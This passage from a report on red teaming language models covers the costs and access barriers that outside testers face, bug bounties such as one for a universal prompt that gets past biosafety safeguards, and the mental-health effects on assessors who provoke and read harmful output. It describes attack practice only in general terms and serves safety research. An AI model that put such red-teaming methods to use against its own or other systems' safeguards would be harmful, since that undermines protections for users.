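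Cost still affects which models outsiders test. *CAREFUL-Bench* had a $100 budget for commercial models, enough to test Claude Haiku 5.5 fully and Sonnet 5.5 partly. Running its three test conditions on both of these and on two pricier Claude models would have cost about $1,010. If other small teams also choose cheaper models, the most expensive ones will get the least independent testing.

Agents are much more expensive to test. Hugging Face reports that budget, rather than skill, is now the first limit on academic groups, journalists and public AI safety institutes when they test the most advanced agents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that some runs of a coding benchmark cost thousands of dollars, which strains small academic groups. It adds that private testing firms have filled part of the gap but publish only some of their information.

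For harmful text, people's time is usually the larger obstacle. The 143 person-days in Ofcom's case study would take up about 13% of a five-person company's annual working time. The company could choose a much smaller exercise, as Ofcom suggests, but one employee with a short list of harms may lack the expertise to judge the replies. Forty hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour would cost $4,000, more than ten times the cost of using the models in the guessing-game study.

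### Access to the models

Some teams have the money and skills for red teaming but lose access to the model. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* describes a laboratory that OpenAI flagged for breaking its terms of use and then banned over its red-teaming work. The ban cut off the laboratory's access to OpenAI's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. The account comes only from a doctoral student there, and the paper does not report whether the laboratory regained access.

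Ofcom describes the same risk for other outsiders. Some developers prohibit external red teaming, and testers may have their accounts suspended or even face legal action. Ofcom also cites Longpre and colleagues, who found that some access programs for researchers favor people who share the company's values. Partly for these reasons, journalists and civil society groups have mostly tried a small number of prompts or tested open models, which anyone can download.

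Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some invited testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They may also share one connection that limits how many requests they can send. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organization METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, testers have to stay on companies' "good side". This gives them a reason to soften their criticism. The article is mostly about tests of hacking ability, but a shared request limit would also slow a large test for harmful text.

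Unofficial resellers are a poor way around a ban. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared the official APIs of well-known models with unofficial services that claim to provide the same models. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the unofficial services deviated unpredictably from the official APIs. A laboratory that relied on such a service could report failures the real model does not have, or miss ones it does have. Open models avoid this problem, but a result for an open model may not apply to the closed one a product uses. Open models can also be expensive to run. Ofcom notes that computing costs can rise tenfold or more when a model is too large for one computer.

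### Shared risk records, data and tools

Shared risk cards can save time identifying harms and the people they affect, but someone still has to test the model and read its replies. Halving the planning time in Ofcom's case study would save about 21 of the 143 person-days, or 15%. The saving would be larger for a team that knows little about the harm, since it might otherwise have to pay for research.

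Public datasets save more of the initial work. Ganguli and colleagues released their attacks partly because not everyone can afford to collect such data. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* identified 107 relevant datasets and code collections in its search for people to interview. Academic groups had produced 39 of these on their own and 34 with industry, while companies had produced 19 on their own.

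Reusing a dataset has drawbacks. The team also adopts the dataset's definitions of harm, which may not suit the team's users. One practitioner found that a dataset of more than 100 supposedly harmful actions consisted mostly of the same ones reworded. Such a set finds few distinct failures despite its size. Old prompts may also miss weaknesses in newer models, so a small team should still write some of its own. Harmful prompts can upset the people who read them, and someone could use the data to train a harmful model, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge.

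Free software reduces the engineering work. Besides the UK institute's Inspect, teams can use Singapore's AI Verify program, which has a catalog of tests for language models. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI has released 100,000 prompts for tests of toxic language. A small team still has to pay for the tested model and an expert's time, and check that the judge works for its product and language.

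Teams can also share results. Hugging Face argues that developers, academics and auditors often pay to repeat tests because earlier testers published only a final score. It promotes a common format for detailed records, including those from Inspect. With these records, a small team could apply its own definition of harm to another team's stored model replies without paying to generate them again. But the replies would show only how the model behaved when the first team tested it.

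### Bounties and legal protection

A company that offers a bounty pays for much of its testing only when testers succeed. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid hackers for each weakness they found in its image features instead of hiring experts at a fixed salary. It gave them an initial list of about 100 kinds of images to look for. Ofcom quotes one of Snap's safety staff, who was surprised that many participants who knew little about AI succeeded through creativity and persistence.

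Large rewards are beyond most small companies. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got past the model's safeguards on all ten of its questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to succeed with several prompts could earn $10,000. By July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) had raised the top reward to $50,000 for two newer models and made the program permanent and private. These rewards are for a rare and serious failure, so they are a poor guide to the cost of finding an offensive reply.

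Bounties also shift costs onto the testers. In a hypothetical challenge where 200 people each spend 40 hours and one wins $50,000, the average pay is $6.25 an hour, but 199 people get nothing. Real bounties pose the same problem for anyone who cannot afford to work unpaid. The organizer still has to pay staff to check the entries.

Legal protection would help researchers who already have the skills and money. In a safe harbor, a developer promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules. The laboratory that lost its API access also needed a promise that the company would not close its account, or at least a quick way to appeal. But no company can protect testers from criminal law. UK law bans creating and possessing child sexual abuse material, so testers cannot directly check whether a model will produce it, even with the developer's permission.

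### Which developers the law requires to test

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add other models. Developers of other general-purpose models are exempt from this requirement. The exemption depends on the model and not on the size of the company, so a small company with a very large model is not exempt.

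According to Ofcom, social media and search services covered by the UK's Online Safety Act must assess the risks of illegal content and of content harmful to children, including risks from any generative AI features the Act covers. They must also take proportionate steps to reduce those risks. The Act does not specifically require red teaming, and these duties do not apply to a company that only supplies a model to such a service. A small social media service may therefore have to assess a chatbot without seeing the developer's red-teaming results, which many developers keep private.

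## What the work does to assessors

Testing a model can also harm the people who do it. Gillespie and colleagues point out that little research exists on red teamers' mental health. Much of the evidence comes from content moderators, who review and remove harmful posts for online platforms.

### Reading, labeling and provoking

An assessor may read harmful output, label large amounts of it, or provoke it by playing a malicious user. One person may do all three in a day, but each could harm them in a different way.

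Repeated contact with other people's suffering, including through reading, can lead to secondary trauma. Its symptoms resemble those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), such as intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. Some people also come to see themselves or the world differently. *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found raised rates of such problems in social workers and first responders.

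The burden may be heavier for assessors who belong to the group being attacked. Google DeepMind's STAR exercise suggested that these assessors are most useful for judging a model's replies, which means asking them to read abuse about people like themselves.

Labeling adds volume and time pressure. According to Spence and colleagues, moderators may have to classify up to 1,000 items in a shift and get more than 95% of them right. The decisions themselves may do no extra damage. *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026) describes experiments comparing people who only viewed images with people who also had to decide what to do about them. In one experiment, the groups did not differ, and in another, negative feelings increased more among those who only viewed the images. If labeling is harder on people than reading, the more likely reasons are the amount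 of material and the pressure to keep up, which an experiment cannot easily reproduce.

Gillespie and colleagues explain that to provoke harmful output, a red teamer may take on the persona of a harasser, trafficker or terrorist, work out how that person would misuse the model, and then assess the result. Some red teamers first study hate groups to learn how members talk.

This work could lead to moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. It could also make it harder for assessors to separate themselves from the role they play. Gillespie and colleagues compare this risk with the "loss of self" sometimes seen in undercover police officers, who break rules for a good cause. They also quote a red teamer who suggested "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work" as a motto.

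### Red teaming as "interactional labor"

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red teaming differs from content moderation because red teamers provoke harmful output, and so help to make the material they look at. They call this work "interactional labor", a cycle in which the red teamer plays a malicious user, anticipates the harm, documents it and starts again.

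Pendse and colleagues argue that taking part in harm can damage people in ways that witnessing it does not, even when the harm is simulated. Red teamers take part in simulated harm, so their employers should treat it as a workplace hazard. The evidence for this argument comes from other kinds of work and from virtual reality.

#### Soldiers and slaughterhouse workers

US veterans who killed people in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers adjusted for demographic differences and exposure to violence. This suggests that a person's own part in the violence matters as well as what they saw. Slaughterhouse workers also have PTSD symptoms and higher rates of depression and anxiety.

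But Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that red teamers harm nobody, whereas the veterans killed people. Moral injury also depends on what a person believes about the act. A red teamer who believes the work protects the public may feel no guilt, although a sense of purpose does not always prevent it. The comparison gives a reason to look for moral injury in red teamers but no basis for estimating how common it is.

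#### Actors

Actors are a closer match, since they know that the role is fictional and that they are hurting no one. Pendse and colleagues describe actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees and then developed similar symptoms in daily life. Other actors confused a character's thoughts with their own or had nightmares about the character's traumas.

These are reports of individual cases, so they show that such effects can occur but not how often. An actor also uses voice and body and may stay with one character for weeks, while a red teamer types and may play several people in a day. The actors in the medical example played people who were suffering, and it is unclear whether playing someone who causes suffering has the same effect.

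#### Virtual reality

The virtual-reality evidence comes from a repeat of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study. Slater and colleagues asked participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory task. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. When she communicated only through text, their stress was lower than when they could see and hear her, but still above baseline.

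The text version is the most relevant of these comparisons because red teamers also interact with an artificial partner through text. However, the stress was a reaction to the task, and the result does not show that it lasted. The participants also had to hurt a character, whereas a red teamer who asks a model for an insult or dangerous instructions usually has no victim in the conversation.

The comparisons make it plausible that provoking harmful output adds to the strain of reading it, but they do not measure how much it adds for red teamers. Measuring that would require comparing people who provoke a model with people who only view its output, which *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) recommends for future research.

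### The survey of Anthropic's reviewers

Ganguli and colleagues surveyed people who worked on Anthropic's 2022 exercise. They received 49 responses from 15 people, who used a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very") to rate ten feelings about the tasks they had just completed. The averages were as follows.

| Negative feelings | Average | Other feelings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upset | 0.31 | Attentive | 1.73 |
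| Ashamed | 0.24 | Active | 1.33 |
| Nervous | 0.24 | Alert | 1.02 |
| Afraid | 0.24 | Determined | 0.98 |
| Hostile | 0.16 | Inspired | 0.92 |

Some reviewers added that the tasks were fun or that they would happily do more. These results are encouraging, but they concern the task of reading and labeling finished transcripts. Surveys and informal feedback also suggested that the people who attacked the models enjoyed their task and had no significant negative emotions, but the paper gives no ratings for that task. Some reviewers may have done both tasks, since they came from the freelance platform Upwork, as did 17 of the 324 attackers.

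A low average can also hide a few bad experiences. If all 49 responses included a rating for "upset", an average of 0.31 could come from 15 ratings of 1 and 34 of 0, or from three ratings of 4, one of 3 and 45 of 0. The second pattern would point to a serious problem for a few people, or for one person who answered several times.

The researchers planned to send the survey after every 100 conversations, but they sent it by hand through a chat channel and answers came in irregularly. Anyone who disliked the work could ignore the survey or leave. The reviewers also worked under good conditions, with hourly pay, daily contact with the researchers and the option to skip a transcript.

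### What the AURA study found

Zhang and colleagues studied people with longer experience of such work. Between June and August 2023, they surveyed 67 content moderators, data labelers and red teamers, and interviewed 22. Nine respondents and seven interviewees did some red teaming. Only four respondents and one interviewee did only red teaming, so its effects are hard to separate from those of moderation or labeling.

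Participants described guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and heightened alertness that continued long after exposure. One survey respondent could no longer watch programs or listen to podcasts about violence or crimes against children. Another called the work "scarring [their] brain for money". An interviewee who did red teaming had to read white supremacist blogs, learn how people there used language, and report back to the team. Zhang and colleagues write that the better people were at red teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves for making a model produce harmful output, but do not report how many red teamers felt this way.

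One red teamer's experience suggests that inventing the prompts is a burden in itself. While using a prepared list, the red teamer found it reassuring to think, "I didn't come up with this." Someone who only read the replies would have no reason to feel that relief.

The survey averages show milder effects than the interviews. Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale, and average sleep quality was between fair and good. People exposed to the material for more hours a week tended to sleep worse (*r* = 0.36), as did those who worked longer without a break from it (*r* = 0.43). Squared, these correlations mean that each measure accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in sleep quality. Zhang and colleagues report the averages for all 67 people but not for the nine red teamers separately.

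They later presented their findings to 14 people in workshops. Participants strongly agreed that the work causes psychological and physical symptoms, but moral injury was among the three findings they agreed with least. The lower agreement on moral injury is weak evidence against it in red teamers, because most of the 14 were moderators, analysts, annotators, designers or managers, and only one described their role as testing AI.

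### Why the two studies differ

The results from Anthropic and *AURA* can both be accurate, because the two groups did different work under different conditions.

| | Anthropic's reviewers | *AURA* survey |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15 freelancers | 67 people, 78% of them full-time employees |
| Work | Reading and labeling transcripts | Moderation, labeling and red teaming |
| Material | Text | Text, images, video and audio |
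| What they reported | Feelings about the tasks they had just done | Longer-term effects, including on sleep |
| Typical experience | Mild or no negative feelings | Fair to good sleep and rare nightmares, with serious problems for some |

Working hours probably explain part of the difference. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 61% of respondents spent 30 to 40 hours a week on content, and more than half had been in their roles for at least two years. The red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on it. One interviewee, who red teamed only occasionally, was satisfied with walks or Tetris after a disturbing image, but thought that people who did such work for six and a half hours a day might need mandatory support.

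How much choice assessors have over their work also matters. Anthropic's attackers could pick their own topics, and its reviewers could skip a transcript. Someone whose job is to test a feature before release may have much less choice. One interviewee described a schedule that was always overbooked.

Both groups were also self-selected. People with strong feelings about the work may have been more eager to talk to Zhang and colleagues, which would make problems look more common than they are. But the researchers also note that they may have missed people who had already left, and those people may have suffered most.

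Low use of support services is another poor measure of harm. Gillespie and colleagues discuss organizers who described red-teaming events as safe because nobody spoke to the therapists on call. Participants may have felt embarrassed to ask or may not have known that help was available.

### What surveys of content moderators show

Pendse and colleagues state that 93.1% of moderators in a survey of 188 had moderate to severe distress. Spence and colleagues, whose survey they cite, report that 34.6% did and that 6.9% scored in the healthy range. The higher figure evidently counts everyone outside the healthy range (100 minus 6.9), including people with low or mild distress.

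The mistake makes a large difference. The survey used the CORE-10, ten questions about the past week that give a score from 0 to 40. According to Spence and colleagues, 53.0% of participants scored above the cutoff between clinical and non-clinical groups, and only 6.9% were in the healthy range. The figure of 93.1% therefore includes people below the clinical cutoff, who made up about 40% of all participants.

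The correct figures still suggest a serious problem. More than a quarter of participants had low wellbeing on a separate measure, compared with about 15% of the general population. In an earlier study of police who dealt with child sexual abuse material, a quarter scored in the clinical range for depression and anxiety.

Spence and colleagues recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, so those who were struggling may have been more likely to respond. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the survey at one international company, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part.

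| | Original survey | Repeat at one company |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy range | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Score of 13 or more, a level linked to clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Distress was less common in the second survey, perhaps because troubled moderators were more likely to answer the first. But that doesn't easily explain why low wellbeing was about equally common in both. The second group was also younger, mostly male and mostly in Asia, and had spent an average of 21 months in the job, compared with 52 in the first. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

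Moderation is not bad for everyone. In the second survey, half of the 89 people who had moved into moderation from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

#### Exposure and working conditions

In both surveys, people who saw distressing content every day had more distress and secondary trauma than people who saw it less than once a month. Spence and DeMarco found a difference of 4.7 points on the CORE-10. This is consistent with repeated exposure causing harm, but participants reported their own exposure to distressing content. A person who is already anxious or depressed may find more of the same material distressing, and so report seeing it more often.

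Spence and colleagues also found that moderators were less distressed if they had supportive colleagues and received feedback about the value of their work, and more distressed if they felt bad about taking breaks. When the researchers added these three factors to their analysis, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the work environment is extremely important.

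The analysis cannot establish that conclusion, though it may be right. Distress may make people talk less to colleagues or feel guiltier about breaks, and the researchers accept that trouble disengaging from work could be a symptom. A link may also still exist even if it is no longer statistically significant. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 166 moderators from several countries, also covers workload, team structure and support as well as exposure.

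People answered each of these surveys only once, so the results cannot show whether distress grew after someone started the job. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months, but the moderators were using a psychological health program during that time, so changes in their wellbeing could come from the work, the program or both.

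### Diagnoses, court cases and settlements

*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a clinical case in Barcelona of a moderator diagnosed with PTSD. A single case cannot show how often the work causes the disorder, but it adds a clinical assessment to evidence that otherwise comes mostly from questionnaires.

Spence and DeMarco cite a Spanish ruling that a moderator's mental health condition was due to work. They also mention that Meta, the owner of Facebook, settled a case in which moderators accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury. According to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025), companies have paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators diagnosed with PTSD. The Spanish ruling is stronger evidence about cause, because a company can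 settle without a court deciding what caused the illness.

The prospect of lawsuits may also limit what the public learns. Spence and DeMarco note that companies have legal and commercial reasons to keep research on their employees' mental health private. Confidentiality agreements can stop workers from discussing their working conditions. Published studies could therefore miss some of the worst workplaces, and perhaps some of the best.

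Red teamers may find it harder than content moderators to bring legal claims over PTSD. Gillespie and colleagues explain that the main US diagnostic manual's criteria for PTSD include repeated exposure to traumatic content at work, and that moderators have used this in lawsuits. Moderators often see recordings of real violence, whereas a red teamer may read about an attack that a model made up. It is less clear whether a doctor or court would treat this as exposure to a traumatic event.

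### What may not carry over from images to text

Moderators' experiences are an uncertain guide to how testing a language model affects assessors, because many moderators see images and videos of real people being hurt. They report that sound makes material much worse, and some mute videos or shrink images to make the work bearable. Text has no sound, and a model's story about torture may have no real victim. People also had weaker stress reactions in the text version of the virtual-reality experiment, which suggests that text affects them less.

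Hate speech, much of which is text, was the most common harmful content in the second survey, reported by 77% of moderators. But neither survey gives separate results for people who saw only text, so the effects of text alone remain unclear. Even the red teamers in *AURA* are an imperfect guide to those effects, since eight of the nine worked with text and six with images.

Text can still do serious harm. In January 2023, Time magazine reported on workers in Kenya who read and labeled text for OpenAI, including descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. One told the magazine that he had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. His account doesn't establish how common such harm is, but it is a reason not to assume that an assessment is safe because it involves no pictures.

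The difference between media may also matter less as models change. Pendse and colleagues point out that models with voices could expose red teamers to harmful sound, which many moderators try to avoid.

### Whether automation spares people

The Kenyan workers' labels helped OpenAI build a tool to detect harmful text. Developers of automated judges may also need human labels, either to train the judges, as MLCommons did for AILuminate, or to check their accuracy.

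A judge can still greatly reduce the total amount of reading. If three people label each of 10,000 replies to train a judge, they do 30,000 readings. For a team that would otherwise have one person read 12,000 replies in every test, total reading is lower from the third test onward. Other teams can use the judge without repeating the labeling. But new languages and types of harm require new labels, and the people who provide them may not work for the company that benefits.

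Checking a judge's work can also make each hour of reading more unpleasant. In the earlier example of 10,000 replies, 2% of them harmful, the judge flagged 670, of which 180 were harmful. An assessor who checks only the flagged replies reads 93% fewer replies but still sees 180 of the 200 harmful ones, so about 27% of what they read is harmful instead of 2%. If they spend the time saved on flagged replies from other tests, they will see about 13 times as many harmful replies per hour as before.

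Automated red teaming should reduce any moral injury from inventing abuse, since a language model writes most of the attacks. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed welcomed automation because it could reduce their exposure. Others expected generative AI to increase the amount of content they had to handle, and several doubted that software could take over the hardest judgments.

Automation may leave people with the worst of the work. Pendse and colleagues suggest that human red teamers will increasingly have to look for harms that automated methods miss because examples of them are rare in the training data. That material could be more extreme than what red teamers see now. Gillespie and colleagues worry that automation will make the remaining workers less visible and draw resources away from their care. Both are predictions, and neither paper measures such a change.

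Moving the work to other people has clearer risks. According to Time, the Kenyan workers took home less than $2 an hour. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, reports that most labeling takes place in low-paid regions such as East Africa, India and the Philippines. It also describes moderators in Colombia who review TikTok content for a contractor. Many say they receive no psychological support, and they face extensive surveillance, wage deductions and targets that can be impossible to meet.

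Contractors can have less protection than employees, even when they work alongside them. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed said that wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors" (workers supplied by an outside company). A developer that counts only its own employees' exposure to harmful text could therefore report a large drop after giving the reading to contractors, even if people read as much of it as before.

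## Protecting assessors

There is much more advice on protecting assessors than evidence about how well it works. Ganguli and colleagues based their protective measures on content moderation research and on interviews with people who had worked on moderators' safety at large technology companies. In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) wrote guidelines for NLP researchers based on workflows they knew. Pendse and colleagues borrowed practices from actors, therapists, war photographers and moderators.

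Zhang and colleagues used their survey and interviews to develop the AURA framework, which has eight recommendations grouped under recruitment, tools, wellness and retention. Workshop participants discussed the recommendations, but the researchers did not test them in a workplace.

### Before the work begins

Kirk and colleagues compare harmful text to the dangerous chemicals that laboratories handle under safety rules. They want research teams to assess the risks before starting work, and either to include at least one member with experience of such material or to study earlier projects closely. Researchers who fill in their checklist, HarmCheck, state how they protected the people who handled the text.

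Assessors also need a specific warning about the content they may see. Anthropic's instructions explained the task, the reasons for it and the kinds of content people might see. AURA recommends putting this information in job descriptions, and one workshop participant called their own team's description "absurdly vague". The framework also recommends training that continues after hiring. For example, an employer could show new staff AI-generated samples of each kind of content they will handle.

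The evidence on warnings is mixed. Some research suggests that they can reinforce harm, although Kirk and colleagues think the benefits probably outweigh this risk. *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that some warnings increase anxiety before people see the material, especially in those who have experienced trauma. It adds that research on content warnings has focused on social media users, who can scroll past a post without losing income. The best argument for warning assessors is that they cannot consent to a risk they don't know about.

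Assessors can also choose their topics. Ganguli and colleagues told attackers to stay within their own risk tolerance. The study had no comparison group with assigned topics, so the effect of choosing on wellbeing is unknown. Free choice can leave some harms untested. A team with a fixed list of harms could let assessors decline any of them, then recruit a specialist for those nobody accepts.

Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers also prepare as some conflict photographers do, by writing down how stress usually affects their body, behavior, emotions and beliefs about the work. Someone who knows they drink more or sleep badly under stress can then cut back sooner. This advice comes from journalism, and Pendse and colleagues did not test it on red teamers.

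### What each side wants from a warning

Qian and colleagues studied how to tell crowdworkers about the risks of a task. They spoke with 15 people who design such tasks, 11 crowdworkers and 3 representatives of crowdwork platforms, for about an hour each. The sessions were separate, which let workers criticize designers and platforms more freely. Participants described their experiences and commented on mock-ups that varied in how specific the warning was and how much control workers and designers had.

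The three groups had different priorities at each stage.

| Stage | Workers | Task designers | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a platform | Protection from sensitive tasks | A large and diverse pool of workers | Protection from liability |
| Deciding on a task | Enough information to choose | Persuading workers to take part | Keeping both workers and designers |
| Doing the task | Freedom to stop | Fully completed tasks | Few abandoned tasks |
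| Getting paid | More money for difficult or harmful work | Good-quality work | Low labor costs without losing workers |
| After a poor warning | A response from the designer | A chance to make up for the mistake | Continued trust in the platform |

People disagreed about filters that hide sensitive tasks, even within the same group. One designer expected most workers to switch such a filter on, which could leave a study short of participants. Some workers preferred to judge each task by its warning, because a filter might leave them with less work. Others cared more about their mental health than about losing tasks. Filters for specific topics could reduce the conflict, but a platform representative said they would require a large set of accurately labeled tasks.

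People also disagreed about what "sensitive" means. One designer took it to mean private information about workers, while another thought of the warnings before films on Netflix. One worker was upset by a task that its designer had not presented as sensitive. A warning that names the content, such as "descriptions of sexual violence", avoids some of this confusion.

A platform representative proposed telling workers the odds as well, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain kind of harmful content. This is useful only if workers also know how many transcripts they will read. At odds of 1 in 100 per transcript, someone who reads 600 should expect to see about six such cases and will almost certainly see at least one.

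Pay was the hardest conflict to resolve. One worker reported earning $12.50 an hour, and several suggested $30 to $50 for this kind of work. Some designers were willing to pay more, but one feared that higher pay would attract people who would otherwise avoid the material. Another suggested not advertising the extra pay, which would deny workers information they need to decide. A platform representative proposed letting workers choose between one harmful question and five additional harmless ones for the same pay. This would reduce the financial pressure to accept the harmful question, but only if the platform had enough harmless work.

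The study identifies conflicts that a team should settle before recruiting crowdworkers. It does not show whether better warnings reduce distress or discourage participation, because participants only gave opinions on mock-ups. The three platform representatives also came from just two platforms.

### During the work

#### Previews and hidden content

Anthropic's reviewers saw a preview of each transcript's harmful text before opening it, so they could decide whether to skip it. Their survey ratings were mostly mild, but there was no comparison group without previews, so it is unclear whether the previews helped. Skipping can distort the findings if reviewers avoid the worst transcripts, so a team should record each skip and offer the transcript to someone else.

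Software can blur images, remove their color or hide faces. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Das, Dang and Lease, who concluded that interactive blurring helps moderators reduce their exposure. In the AURA survey, people who worked longer without a break tended to rate blurring (*r* = 0.34) and hiding faces (*r* = 0.48) as more useful. These ratings are users' opinions, which are weaker evidence than a measured change in distress.

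There is less evidence on protecting assessors who read text. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2024 that studies of protective technology had mainly covered images and video. Kirk and colleagues suggest masking harmful words, much as images are blurred, but they report no test and accept that masking could interfere with labeling. An assessor who cannot see a slur may not know which group it targets or whether the speaker has reclaimed it. Masking also does little to protect assessors from a calmly worded reply that encourages self-harm.

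Some people on a team don't need to see the real text. Kirk and colleagues recommend that engineers build and check their software with harmless dummy text and switch to the real text only when they need it.

#### Time limits and varied tasks

Ganguli and colleagues encouraged assessors to limit their time on the task, take breaks and alternate with less harmful work, but let them decide whether to do so. Pendse and colleagues borrow a comparison from conflict journalism, which likens distressing material to radiation because the risk grows with the dose. Neither group established a safe daily limit. The AURA survey linked long unbroken exposure to poor sleep, which supports regular breaks but does not show how long a session should be.

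Hours alone are a crude measure of exposure, because an hour of mild insults may affect an assessor much less than an hour of text about child abuse. Participants in the AURA study preferred measures that combined the severity of the content, its amount and the time spent on it.

Varied work may help with compassion fatigue, a loss of compassion that therapists and social workers can develop from seeing many similar cases. Pendse and colleagues therefore suggest giving red teamers a range of projects, as some researchers recommend for social workers, but they do not test this on red teamers.

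#### Pay by time

Anthropic's advisers recommended paying for time because quotas add stress. Ganguli and colleagues could pay the reviewers this way but not most attackers, because of how the attackers' platform handled payment.

The researchers also gave reviewers closer support because they thought reviewing might be riskier than attacking. If Pendse and colleagues are right that provoking harm adds its own strain, the attackers needed similar support.

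Hourly pay does not remove all pressure on assessors. Many participants in the AURA study felt they had to work long hours because employers measured their productivity by time worked or content reviewed. One participant worried that a career event would cut into their required production hours. Employers therefore need to count breaks, training and debriefing as working time.

### An exposure plan

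Suppose a team wants three people to read each of 1,000 transcripts, as in Anthropic's review, and each reading takes three minutes. The total is

1,000 × 3 × 3 minutes = 9,000 minutes = 150 hours.

With five assessors each reading for two hours a day, the work takes 15 working days, and each person reads 600 transcripts in 30 hours. The two-hour limit is an assumption, somewhat above the median of 1.5 unbroken hours a day that red teamers reported in the AURA survey.

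The limit spreads out the exposure but doesn't reduce it. With ten assessors, each would read for only 15 hours, but twice as many people would see the material. To reduce total exposure, the team has to cut the number of readings, which may make its verdicts less accurate.

For a simple estimate, suppose every reader judges a transcript correctly with probability *p* = 0.8, independently of the others. Three readers who decide by majority are then right with probability

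*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.896.

| Plan | Readings | Hours in total | Hours per assessor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 80% correct |
| Two readers | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 64% agreed and correct, 4% agreed and wrong, 32% disputed |
| Two readers, and a third for disputes | 2,320 | 116 | 23.2 | 89.6% correct |
| Three readers for every transcript | 3,000 | 150 | 30 | 89.6% correct |

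A second reader adds 50 hours of exposure and shows which verdicts are doubtful. When both readers agree, they are right about 94% of the time (64 out of 68). But choosing at random when they disagree would bring overall accuracy back to 80%, so the team needs a third opinion on those verdicts.

Using a third reader only for disputes takes 34 fewer hours than using three readers for everything, and it gives the same final verdicts because a third reader cannot outvote two who agree. Compared with a single reader, it corrects 96 more verdicts for 66 more hours of reading, or about 41 minutes per correction. The extra reading may be worthwhile for a harm that could kill someone but excessive for mild rudeness.

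Real readers often make the same mistakes, so extra readings will usually improve accuracy by less than this. How often readers disagree also varies. If the team's readers had the same kappa as Anthropic's reviewers (0.55), and again assuming 50% agreement by chance, the team would need about 225 third readings instead of 320.

An even division of hours can still be unfair. Suppose only one of the five assessors belongs to a group that is abused in 200 of the transcripts. If each transcript goes to three assessors chosen at random, that person will read about 120 of the 200. If the team sends that person all 200 because of their expertise, they will spend ten of their 30 hours reading abuse of people like themselves. The team could recruit more people from that group or ask for the person's judgment only on disputed cases.

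The plan also limits only the work an assessor does for one team. A crowdworker who stops after two hours may take a similar task from another company to make up a day's income. A daily limit protects such workers better if the team also offers paid work on harmless material.

### After a session

Actors use "de-roling" to separate themselves from a character after a performance. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers think of the malicious user they play as a separate person, and use a different computer profile or chat application for the role. Red teamers could also borrow a ritual from people who view distressing footage, such as imagining that they put on a protective raincoat beforehand. These practices require few resources and are relevant to the concern that role-play blurs a person's sense of self. But Pendse and colleagues only describe how other professions use them, and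 do not measure their effect on red teamers.

Debriefing means talking about the experience with others. Actors discuss how it felt to play a role, and red teamers could do the same after a session. Kirk and colleagues recommend a broader discussion at the end of a project, covering its expected benefits, unexpected problems and lessons for next time. They also recommend regular check-ins during the project, with ways to give feedback individually or anonymously.

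#### Peer support and counseling

Pendse and colleagues cite a study in which moderators who talked to colleagues had less distress, as did those with access to mental health services. As in the other moderator surveys, it is unclear whether talking to colleagues reduced distress. Using the services was not significantly linked to lower distress, but counseling may still have helped, because the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek it.

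Pendse and colleagues recommend paying current and former moderators to support red teamers, and suggest journaling for people who don't want to describe what they have seen. In the AURA survey, journaling and professional support each averaged 3.9 out of 5 for usefulness, and disconnecting from work averaged 4.1. One interviewee valued group therapy because others had similar experiences, while another found therapy at work a waste of time because they could not discuss problems outside work.

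Some employers run broader wellbeing programs that teach ways to cope with stress, but the 18-month study of moderators in such a program does not isolate the program's effect. Small teams may not be able to afford a program or a counselor. Kirk and colleagues suggest that such teams use university or company services where available, and otherwise direct people to free public resources.

#### Follow-up surveys

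A team can avoid the irregular responses Anthropic received by building its wellbeing survey into the task software. It should also ask the same questions before the project and some weeks afterward, and check individual high scores as well as averages.

Missing survey answers may be a warning sign. One crowdworker in the risk-disclosure study skipped a request for feedback because the task had been so stressful. Making the survey compulsory would burden people when they most need to stop. A team could pay people for the time and let them answer later.

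### How protection fails

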